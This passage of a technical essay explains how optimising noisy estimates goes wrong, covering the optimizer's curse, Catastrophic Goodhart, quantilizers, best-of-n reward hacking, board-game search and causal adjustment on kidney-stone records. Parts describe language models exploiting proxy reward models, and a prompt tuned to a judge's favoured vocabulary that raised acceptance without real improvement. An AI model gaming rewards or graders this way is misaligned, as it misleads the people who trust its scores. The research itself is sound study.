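A second difficulty is that an ordering leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. If three outcomes are equally likely by default, getting the best one scores log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, whether it is far better than the second-best or barely better. Including utilities is hard because a sensible measure shouldn't depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of the utility scale. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring every utility from the worst outcome and calculating what share of the default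 expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With utilities of 0, 9 and 10, the best outcome accounts for 10/19 of the total and scores 0.93 bits. If a fourth outcome is added with utility −1,000 and probability zero, the share becomes 1,010/3,019 and the score rises to 1.58 bits. This is almost exactly what the ordering alone gives, so adding an outcome that can't happen leaves the utilities with almost no effect on the score.

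The post also considers John Wentworth's proposal to turn utilities into a probability distribution and express expected utility as a description length. One extra bit then equals one extra unit of utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the number of bits. The post ends without a measure that passes the tests it sets.

### The optimizer's curse

Real agents usually have only an estimate of each action's expected utility. The estimate may be off because the agent looked just a few moves ahead in a game, or because a confounder distorted the data it learned from. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that if every estimate is too high by the same amount, the ranking and the choice stay the same. Errors that differ between actions cause trouble, because an agent that picks the highest estimate favours actions whose errors happen to be positive.

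The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their simplest example, which *Optimizer’s curse* quotes, three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option is disappointed by 0.85 on average. For 30 such options, *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* reports an average disappointment of about two standard deviations.

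The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because an option can then have the highest estimate by actually being better. For three true values spaced one standard deviation apart, the 2006 paper reported an average disappointment of 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected to 0.54 in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The agent picks the best option 73 per cent of the time in this case. The average disappointment falls to 0.07 only when the values are three standard deviations apart.

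As before, the n actions have standard normal true values, but each estimate now adds an independent standard normal error to the true value. The estimates therefore have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of 100 averages √2 × 2.51 = 3.55. Because the value and the error have the same distribution, each makes up half of any given estimate on average. The action with the highest estimate therefore has an average true value of 1.77.

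| n | Best action, exact evaluation | Winner's estimate | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The agent's capability still rises with n, but more slowly than it expects. In every row, the agent attains 71 per cent (1/√2) of what exact evaluation would give. An agent with 100 noisy estimates does about as well as one that evaluates 16 actions exactly. Its regret also grows with n, from 0.17 for two actions to 0.95 for a thousand.

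If the errors have standard deviation σ, the winner's true value is the exact-evaluation figure divided by √(1 + σ²). This lets us compare more actions with better estimates:

| | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| n = 100 | 1.77 | 2.24 |
| n = 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.90 |

Starting from 100 actions and σ = 1, halving the errors adds 0.47, nearly as much as using ten times as many actions, which adds 0.52. Doing both adds 1.13, more than the sum of the two gains, because better estimates multiply the gain from the extra actions.

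### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy Smith and Winkler proposed is Bayesian. Before looking at an estimate, the agent has a prior distribution for the true value, with mean μ and variance τ². After seeing the estimate, it should expect the true value to be

μ + τ²/(τ² + σ²) · (estimate − μ)

This shrinks the estimate toward the prior mean, and shrinks it more when the estimate is noisier. With μ = 0 and τ = σ = 1, it halves every estimate, so the winning 3.55 becomes 1.77. If the prior and the error size are right, the average disappointment is zero, however many options the agent compares. The ideal agent of the decision rule does not have this problem, because even when it is very unsure what an action will lead to, the expected utilities it compares are already correct averages over that uncertainty.

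Halving all the estimates leaves them in the same order, so in this example shrinkage corrects the agent's forecast without changing its choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, likewise argues that the curse makes the forecast too optimistic but the decision may be perfectly good. Its example is a decision tree where chance picks a branch and the agent then chooses between two options. Suppose the two options on each branch are equally good and their estimates have errors with standard deviation 1. The agent will overrate its choice on each branch by 0.56 on average. Because the bias is upward on every branch, averaging over the branches doesn't remove it, and the agent will overrate the whole tree by 0.56.

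Shrinkage can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose A has an estimate of 2 with σ = 2 and B has an estimate of 1 with σ = 0.5. With a standard normal prior, A's estimate shrinks to 2/5 = 0.4 and B's to 1/1.25 = 0.8, so the agent should take B. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) attributes slow checkout lanes and dull second dates to the optimizer's curse. A shopper should discount the apparent speed of a lane they have only seen from a distance more than that of a lane they use every week.

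All this depends on knowing τ and σ. An agent that thinks its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, when the true figure is 1, will divide 3.55 by 1.25 and expect 2.84, but the option it picks will be worth about 1.07 less than that on average. An agent that knows σ can work out τ from the variance of its estimates, which is τ² + σ². If it doesn't know σ, one estimate per option isn't enough to distinguish varied options measured well from near-identical options measured badly. It needs repeated measurements, or a record of how earlier estimates turned out.

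### Errors with heavy tails

With normal errors, a higher estimate always means a higher expected true value, but this isn't true for every kind of error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study an estimate U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error, and examine how the average of V changes as the agent demands ever higher values of U. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

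How much of a high estimate is error depends on the tails, meaning how quickly the probability of extreme values falls off. Suppose the true value V and the error X are both standard normal, and the estimate U = V + X is 10. The most likely explanation is that V and X are both about 5, since a single standard normal variable would almost never reach 10. Suppose instead that V is still standard normal but X exceeds x with probability 1/x³ (for x above 1). Then X has a one in a thousand chance of being 10 or more, while V has only about a one in 3.5 million chance of being 5 or more, so nearly all of an estimate of 10 is probably error.

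| Estimate | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

As n grows, the winning estimate rises without limit, but if the errors are heavy-tailed, the winner's average true value eventually falls back toward zero, the average for an action picked at random. Kwa and colleagues prove this for errors whose tails are heavy in a slightly stronger sense than usual, provided that the tail of the true value V is sufficiently lighter. They also prove that the winner's average true value rises without limit if the tails of the errors fall faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit. Some distributions satisfy the conditions of neither theorem. For example, if the error exceeds x with probability e^(−x) and V is standard normal, the winner's average true value levels off at 1.

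An agent that knows its errors are heavy-tailed can protect itself by calculating these expected values and choosing the action estimated at 5 over the one estimated at 100. Multiplying every estimate by the same fraction doesn't help, because the action estimated at 100 still ranks first.

People who train language models often use a different safeguard: they penalise the trained policy for moving away from a base policy. They usually measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. Picking the best of n samples keeps the divergence small. Wahi cites a bound of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for n = 100. But a small divergence does not protect against heavy-tailed errors. In the example above, errors over 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. A policy that raises this to one in a thousand increases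 the average estimate by about 1.5, with a divergence of only 0.013, and leaves the average true value unchanged. Raising the probability of errors over a million to one in a million gives the same increase with a divergence of about 0.00003.

Kwa and colleagues looked for evidence of how heavy the tails of real errors are in two reward models, which are models trained to score a language model's answers as people would. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model, and another 16,000 strings written by a language model with the larger one. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. A search for text that would trick the larger model found nothing with an extreme score. These results suggest that the errors have light tails but can't establish it, because the scores combine true value and error. Both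 of Kwa and colleagues' results about the winner's true value also require errors and true values to be independent, which they think is probably not the case in practice.

### Quantilizers

An agent can stop short of maximising its estimates instead of correcting them. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a method called quantilization. The agent starts with a base distribution γ over actions, such as how often a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by estimated expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from that fraction in proportion to γ. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions that the base distribution might produce.

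The guarantee takes one step to derive. Cutting away everything but the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q, so the quantilizer takes any action a with probability at most γ(a)/q. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be a cost that the utility estimate leaves out. Then

expected cost ≤ Σ_a (γ(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under γ

Suppose one in 10,000 of the actions people take is a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm, so the base distribution has an expected harm of 0.1. If q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10, even if every disaster ranks in the top 1 per cent. A maximiser's expected harm could be the full 1,000. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are disasters. It also holds when estimation errors are heavy-tailed, because an enormous estimate doesn't make an action any more likely to be chosen than others in the top fraction.

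A comment in *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests taking the best of N samples from the base distribution as a simpler method that is almost as good. An action can be chosen only if it is among the N samples, so its probability of being chosen is at most N times its base probability, γ(a). The expected harm from the best of 100 samples is therefore at most 100 times that of a single sample, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. With standard normal estimates, the quantilizer's chosen action has an average estimate of 2.67, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100. Taylor proved that no strategy with the same limit can do better than the quantilizer.

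The bound is useless if the base distribution is too dangerous. If one action in a hundred is disastrous under that distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may choose a disastrous action every time without violating the bound. The bound also weakens quickly when the agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately. With q = 0.1 at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution, so the bound gives almost no protection against a disaster that needs all ten steps. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that Taylor found quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and says that much depends on how we specify the base distribution γ.

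Choosing at random among the top actions doesn't help if they share the same flaw. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a case where one corrupt state gives a false high reward and many policies lead to it. The policies with the highest rewards all exploit that state, so a random choice among them still leads there.

The bound also assumes that the hidden effects are costs. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers estimates that can leave out benefits as well. Suppose half the actions people take have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden cost of 1,000. The top fraction could consist entirely of the harmful half, even though the average hidden effect is zero. Carey shows that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If hidden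 losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either maximising or imitating has a better guarantee than anything in between.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with misleading scores. One rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward when the real aim was to travel without falling. In all three, an agent trained to maximise the score got a high score but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including video pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The results are weak evidence about the method itself because Carey's programs only approximated a quantilizer, using a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations.

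### Best-of-n experiments with language models

Language models are convenient for testing this because a researcher can generate n answers, keep the one a reward model scores highest, and then check how good it really is. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced a setup that later studies followed. They trained proxy reward models on the preferences of a fixed "gold" reward model, which stood in for the true value, and found that optimizing the proxy too hard lowered the gold score.

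Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, used the same design with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. They trained small proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 preferences, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. In some runs the gold score rose with n, peaked and then fell. They also ran a more artificial test, where the proxy was exact except that it reversed the ranking of the highest-scoring answers. The true score again fell once n was large enough. When the reversal affected only the top 5 per cent of answers, picking less greedily still raised the true score by about 10 per cent from around n = 50. Their method, soft best-of-n, picks each answer with a probability that increases with its score. Calibrating it requires some true scores.

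The average true value under best-of-n can change direction more than once as n grows, even when the true reward is bounded. This contradicts a theorem in the same paper, which says it changes direction at most once. Suppose true values are standard normal, capped at plus or minus 6 to keep them bounded, and the scorer is exact except that a random 1 per cent of answers get 10 extra points. The winner's average true value rises from 0 at n = 1 to about 1.5 at n = 25, because most batches of that size contain no faulty scores. It falls to about 0.8 at n = 200, when a batch usually has one or two faulty scores and one of those answers wins regardless of its quality. By n = 1,000 it is back to 1.5, because a batch then has about ten faulty scores and the best of those answers wins. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if the true value changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.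 Without that assumption, a peak in an experiment doesn't prove that a larger n would do worse.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured accuracy on questions with known answers, using a three-billion-parameter language model and up to 512 samples per question. They compared the reward model with a penalty for unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers to grade-school maths problems (GSM8K). The penalty is the size of this network's prediction error, which is large when an answer is unlike those it was trained on. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first at the best number of samples and then at 512.

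| Questions | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 81.3, 80.3 | 82.6, 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5, 8.5 | 13.6, 11.9 | 12.3, 10.1 |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, 1.7 | 22.9, 22.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On the reasoning questions, choosing the answer with the highest reward-model score from 512 samples almost never gives a correct one. Subtracting a penalty from uncertain scores serves much the same purpose as shrinking noisy estimates, and combining the score with the penalty works best on GSM8K. On the other two sets, the most accurate method ignores the reward model and picks the most typical answer. A better correction can't fix a score that has so little relation to whether an answer is correct. These experiments used small models, so the size of the drop in accuracy may differ for larger ones.

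The search can be over prompts as well as answers. Wahi describes a production system that worked this way, with another language model judging the results. One change to a prompt raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt included vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system's precision at identifying defects had not improved.

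## Searching more moves in board games

In the best-of-n experiments, the number of answers and the quality of the scores both affected the result. Board games make it easier to study the effect of search alone, because their rules give the player a perfect world model. A chess program can compute exactly which position each legal move leads to. Its estimate of who is winning can still be wrong, because it can rarely search to the end of the game.

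### How plans multiply

With b legal moves per turn, there are b^d possible sequences of moves over d turns, counting each player's move as one turn. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) gives an average of roughly 30 legal moves for chess. This gives 30⁶ = 729 million sequences of six turns, and about 590 trillion of ten. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the chess program Stockfish searched 70 million positions per second. At that speed, a full search would take about 10 seconds for six turns and 98 days for ten. Doubling the speed would extend the search by only a fifth of a turn in the same time, because 30^0.2 is about 2.

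A policy is more than a sequence of moves because it must include an answer to each of the opponent's possible replies. A policy for the player's next two moves consists of one first move, plus a second move for each of the 30 possible replies, so there are 30 × 30³⁰ policies, or about 6 × 10⁴⁵. The player can avoid comparing them one by one by working backwards through the 30³ = 27,000 sequences. It finds its best second move after each reply, assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that leaves the player worst off, and picks the first move with the best result.

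Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with less work. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees a draw, and then finds that one reply to another move wins for the opponent. It can drop that other move without checking the remaining 29 replies. If the program looks at the best moves first, a ten-turn search needs only about 49 million final positions instead of 590 trillion. Real programs don't order moves perfectly, but they also take risks to save time. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that Stockfish searches promising lines beyond its reported depth and stops short of that depth on unpromising ones.

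If A is the set of legal moves, searching deeper gives the agent better estimates for the same 30 or so actions without adding new ones. If A is the set of policies, searching deeper lets the agent evaluate more of them. A gain from search in a game is therefore also a gain in the accuracy of the agent's estimates.

### Tree search with a learned evaluation

DeepMind's programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use a neural network to choose which lines to examine. For any position, the network outputs a prior probability P for each legal move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a search that repeats these steps:

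1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising move at each turn until reaching a position that the network hasn't evaluated.
2. Have the network evaluate that position.
3. Update the average value of every move along the path, switching the sign at each turn because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives the rule that decides which move is most promising in a small chess program of this kind. It is the move a with the highest

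Q(a) + 1.5 · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried a, and N is the number of visits to the position. The second term is larger for moves with a high prior and few visits.

Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. It has tried a pawn capture 80 times, with P = 0.6 and an average value of 0.10, and a quiet move 9 times, with P = 0.1 and an average value of 0.05. The capture scores 0.10 + 0.11 = 0.21 and the quiet move scores 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20, so the search tries the capture again. If it now finds a reply that wins at once for the opponent, the capture's average drops to 0.086 and its score to 0.197. The quiet move now scores 0.201, so the search tries it next.

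When the search budget runs out, the program typically plays the move with the most visits. A move with only a few visits can have the highest average by luck, so choosing by visits gives some protection against the optimizer's curse. During training, the program plays against itself, and the network learns to predict the visit counts and the winner. The results of earlier searches therefore improve the priors for later ones.

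### Measured gains from search

In the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above its opponent should score about 75 per cent. AlphaGo Zero reached a Go rating of 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. The same network reached 3,055 when it played the move with the highest prior probability, without searching. According to the Elo formula, the version without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with it, which is too rare to test in practice.

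In chess, the gain from extra search has shrunk as programs have improved. *The New Chess World Champion*, from around 2015, estimates that doubling an engine's speed adds about 30 points, compared with an estimate of 50 a decade earlier. Braun found the same pattern within one program. He trained a network with 6.3 million parameters for two and a half days, then played it against Stockfish 13 in 100-game matches with different search budgets.

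| Positions searched per move | Rating | Gain per doubling since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 |

Each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points. Some of the slowdown may come from chess itself, since strong players draw often and draws compress the rating scale. At the largest budget, 56 of the 100 games against the closest opponent were draws.

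In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones then varied the search budget of some of the networks from 1 to 512 positions per move. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) points out that training always used 64, so only the search during play varied. Jones found that a network trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, until there was no search left to remove.

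Jones also found that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. With 2n draws against n, the first player has the highest of all 3n numbers with probability 2/3. In this toy model, ten times the compute gives odds of 10 to 1, or 400 Elo points. Jones measured about 500 for training compute, and the trade-off with search then implies about 425 for ten times the search. Jones says this close match could be a coincidence. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. The toy model fits Braun's chess program badly at large budgets, where the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points.

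### How many moves, and which ones

AlphaZero played a 100-game match against Stockfish in 2017, winning 28 games and drawing the other 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined nearly 900 times as many. This suggests that choosing the right positions, or judging them better, matters more than examining many of them, but we can't tell from the match how much each contributed. We also can't tell whether AlphaZero needed less computation, because it does far more calculation per position and the two programs ran on different hardware.

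Braun ran a cleaner test while looking for ways to speed up his program. He compared picking positions one at a time with picking 16 at once, before any of the 16 had been evaluated. The network and the number of evaluations stay the same, but the search has less information to guide its choices. Picking 16 at once makes the program about 235 Elo points weaker with 100 evaluations per move, and about 45 points weaker with 1,000, because a larger search evaluates most of the important positions anyway.

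More evaluations can also make up for a worse network. Braun trained a compact network, one-thirteenth the size of its teacher, on the teacher's stored games. It was 291 points weaker than the teacher when each searched 64 positions, and it needed 850 positions to match the teacher. In a separate experiment with a larger student, the teacher's lead grew from 176 points at 25 searches each to 258 at 250 each. The stronger network gained more from extra search, just as better estimates multiplied the gain from extra actions in the best-of-n calculations.

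Ruoss and colleagues built a chess program that plays without search. They had Stockfish score every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which produced 15.3 billion scores, and trained transformers to predict them. The program evaluates each legal move once and plays the one with the highest predicted score. The largest version has 270 million parameters and earned a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs there, its rating was 2,299. The difference may arise because people resign lost positions that a program would play on, and because other programs are better at exploiting the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes.

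The table gives ratings from a tournament between programs. AlphaZero and the open-source program Leela Chess Zero each played with the prior alone, with the value output alone, and with a search of 400 simulations.

| Program | Prior only | Value only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search added 478 rating points to the better of AlphaZero's searchless versions and 440 to the better of Leela's. But Leela's value output without search came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with search. Ruoss and colleagues' transformers were rated 2,025 with 9 million parameters and 2,299 with 270 million. The larger model's 274-point advantage came from better estimates of the same legal moves. Ruoss and colleagues report that the chess-specific networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) play better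 than theirs at a similar size and use less computation.

Much of the transformers' skill comes from earlier search by Stockfish, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days to score the training moves. The transformers also needed some help from search during play. When several moves all win, their scores are almost equal, so a transformer can keep switching between winning plans without finishing the game. In these positions, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top moves.

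The 2,130-point gap between AlphaGo Zero and its network playing without search doesn't isolate search's contribution, because the network learned by imitating searches. With thinking time fixed at five seconds, two changes to the network's design improved AlphaGo by about 600 points each. Some of that gain came from faster evaluation, which allowed more search.

### What a computation is worth

Search takes time, so an agent also has to decide when to stop. Ortega (2010), in *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, identifies the computation required as one of two major problems with maximising expected utility. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each computation as an action with its own expected utility. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's final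 choice of move, minus the utility lost by spending the time.

Suppose move A has a 0.50 chance of winning, and the current estimate for move B is 0.40. Searching B further would change its estimate to 0.60 or 0.20, with equal probability. The player would switch to B in the first case and keep A in the second, so its expected chance of winning rises to 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.55. The search is worthwhile if the time it uses lowers the chance of winning by less than 0.05. If the search could only change B's estimate to 0.45 or 0.35, it would not help, because the player would choose A either way.

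The agent can't calculate these values exactly for every possible computation, since that would take even longer than the search. Russell and Wefald's practical method values one computation at a time, as if the agent would act straight afterwards. This can make the agent stop searching too early. If each search of B moves its estimate up or down by 0.08, one search can't change the choice, but two searches have a one in four chance of bringing B to 0.56. Together they are worth 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.015, before accounting for the time they take.

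Braun tried to save computation during training by searching some positions less than others. He found that more search helped most in contested positions, as Russell and Wefald's account would predict. A learned controller gave these positions more of the search and agreed with a much deeper search more often, using about the same total computation. But the networks trained this way were 60 to 100 points weaker. Braun suggests that the short searches mostly repeated what the network already knew, so it learned little from them. The value of a search during training depends on what the network learns from it as well as on the move it finds.

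### Charging for information

Another model of limited computation charges the agent for departing from its habits. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, give the agent a prior policy p₀, which it follows if it does no thinking. (This is Daniel Braun, not Bertil Braun, who trained the chess program.) The agent chooses its policy p to maximise

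expected utility − (1/β) · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where KL is the divergence that best-of-n methods keep small. The solution is

p(a) = p₀(a) · exp(βU(a)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A higher β means cheaper computation. The agent follows its prior at β = 0 and approaches a perfect maximiser as β grows.

Take three chess moves with utilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, where the best move has the lowest prior:

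| β | Move 1 (U = 0.4) | Move 2 (U = 0.5) | Move 3 (U = 0.7) | Expected utility | Divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (prior) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.460 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.563 | 0.311 | 0.127 | 0.469 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 0.051 | 0.935 | 0.686 | 2.8 |

At β = 1, the agent stays close to its prior, but at β = 20 it plays the best move 93 per cent of the time. An agent can reach these probabilities by drawing a move from the prior, accepting it with probability exp(β(U − 0.7)), and drawing again if it rejects the move. This takes 1.3 draws on average at β = 1 and 9.3 at β = 20.

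A better prior reduces the number of bits needed. Playing move 3 every time takes log₂(1/0.1) = 3.3 bits if the prior gives it a probability of 0.1, but only 1 bit if the prior gives it a probability of 0.5. Training a network improves its prior in this way, which may help explain why training could replace search in Hex.

Gottwald and Braun use the divergence to represent any resource the agent might run short of, but it can be a poor measure of difficulty. If 30 moves are equally likely under the prior, choosing the right one always requires log₂ 30 = 4.9 bits, whether it leads to a checkmate two turns away or one that takes twenty turns of search to find.

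### Repeated sampling with a checker

Some problems have a reliable way to check answers, such as running tests on a computer program or verifying a proof with a proof assistant. A language model can then make many attempts at such a problem and keep any that pass. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.01, that is 63 per cent for 100 attempts and 99.3 per cent for 500.

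Brown and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). One model fixed 15.9 per cent of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each, and 56 per cent with 250. For maths problems, the researchers used no automatic checker and instead picked answers by majority vote or with a reward model. These methods stopped improving after a few hundred samples, even though the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising.

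The average failure rate over many problems often falls much more slowly than the formula gives for a single problem. In 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues traced this to variation in difficulty, since the problems that remain unsolved are mostly those with a tiny p. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so each tenfold reduction in failures takes about ten times as many attempts.

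Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) also uses a checker to guide its search. Language models propose changes to a program, the checker automatically scores the results, and the best programs become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 required by applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. Anyone can confirm the result by multiplying it out, regardless of how many earlier attempts failed.

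A checker that sometimes passes wrong answers puts a limit on what more attempts can achieve. Suppose it passes every correct answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the agent submits the first answer that passes. That answer is correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) · f)

With p = 0.001 and f = 0.01, an answer that passes has only a 9 per cent chance of being correct. More attempts make it more likely that some answer will pass, but they don't make that answer more likely to be correct. Reducing f to 0.0001 raises the chance that it is correct to 91 per cent.

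## Choosing a treatment from hospital records

A doctor choosing between two treatments has far fewer actions to compare than a chess program, but has to infer their effects from records of what happened to earlier patients. If the doctor misreads those records, thinking for longer about the two treatments won't help.

The usual example is a set of British kidney-stone patients. In *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986) counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone or had shrunk to less than 2 mm after three months. Treatment A is open surgery, and treatment B is percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation.

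| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| B | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than B on both small and large stones, but B did better overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because large stones are harder to treat and surgeons mostly used A on them. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reports that 77 per cent of patients with large stones had open surgery (treatment A), compared with 24 per cent of those with small stones.

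Suppose two agents each have to treat a new patient from the same population, and nobody has measured the stone. Both agents have these records, the action set {A, B}, and a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure, but they can still choose differently.

### Conditioning and intervening

One agent compares success rates among the patients who received each treatment, which is conditioning on the treatment. It finds P(success | A) = 0.780 and P(success | B) = 0.826, so it chooses B.

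The other agent wants to know what will happen if it sets the treatment itself, and for this it needs a causal model. Gutmann (2025), in *Actions and their Effects*, draws one with three arrows:

- stone size → treatment
- stone size → success
- treatment → success

Stone size is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, which makes it a confounder. It would make treatment and success correlate even if both operations worked equally well. With s for the size, t for the treatment and r for the result, the graph splits the probability of any combination into three factors:

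P(s, t, r) = P(s) · P(t | s) · P(r | t, s)

Each factor represents a separate mechanism, and an agent can change one without disturbing the others. An agent that sets the treatment to a, whatever the size of the stone, replaces the surgeons' habits, P(t | s), with its own choice. This removes the arrow from stone size to treatment. Summing the remaining factors over sizes gives the back-door adjustment formula:

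P(r | do(a)) = Σ_s P(r | a, s) · P(s)

The conditioning agent's figure can be written in almost the same way:

P(r | a) = Σ_s P(r | a, s) · P(s | a)

Only the weights differ. The conditioning agent in effect judges A on a group with 25 per cent small stones and B on a group with 77 per cent. The adjusting agent judges both on the whole population, where 357 of 700 patients, or 51 per cent, had small stones:

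- A: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833
- B: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

It therefore chooses A. The conditioning agent expects a success rate of 82.6 per cent from B, but if the graph is right, it gets 77.9 per cent. Its regret is then 0.054, or about 54 more failures per 1,000 patients than with A.

The two agents agree if a scan shows the size of the stone. In the graph, treatment and success have no other common cause, so among patients with stones of the same size, conditioning on a treatment and intervening to assign it give the same probability of success. Treatment A has the higher success rate in both columns, so both agents choose it.

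The calculation assumes that the success rates for each size and treatment would stay the same if doctors changed how they chose. Bottou, in *Confounding*, makes this assumption explicit and asks what it implies for other ways of assigning treatments. The four possible policies for a doctor who can see the stone size come out as follows:

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A for everyone | 83.3% |
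| A for small stones, B for large | 81.2% |
| B for small stones, A for large | 80.0% |
| B for everyone | 77.9% |

Bottou finds it reassuring that surgeons kept open surgery for the most serious cases, because open surgery is more invasive and has more complications. The success rates alone don't support that practice, because A's advantage is 6.4 percentage points for small stones and only 4.3 for large ones. Cost is a better argument for B. Charig and colleagues estimated £3,500 for open surgery and £1,861 for the keyhole operation, so treating everyone with A would cost about £30,000 for each additional success. A health service that would rather spend the money elsewhere could rationally choose B for that reason, but not because of B's overall success rate of 83 per cent.

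### Which variables to adjust for

*Confounding and Simpson's paradox* (Julious and Mullee, 1994) uses these records as an illustration and defines confounding as occurring when exposure and outcome are both strongly associated with a third variable. Charig (1995) quotes the definition in a letter of the same title. Stone size fits this definition, but so do some variables that an agent should not adjust for.

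*The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) gives an example where the third variable is blood pressure at the end of a drug study. The drug affects blood pressure, which affects recovery. If the two columns of the kidney table recorded low and high blood pressure after the operation, and nothing influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, B would work partly by lowering blood pressure in more patients. Adjusting for blood pressure would wrongly remove that benefit. The pooled figures would be correct, and the agent should choose B.

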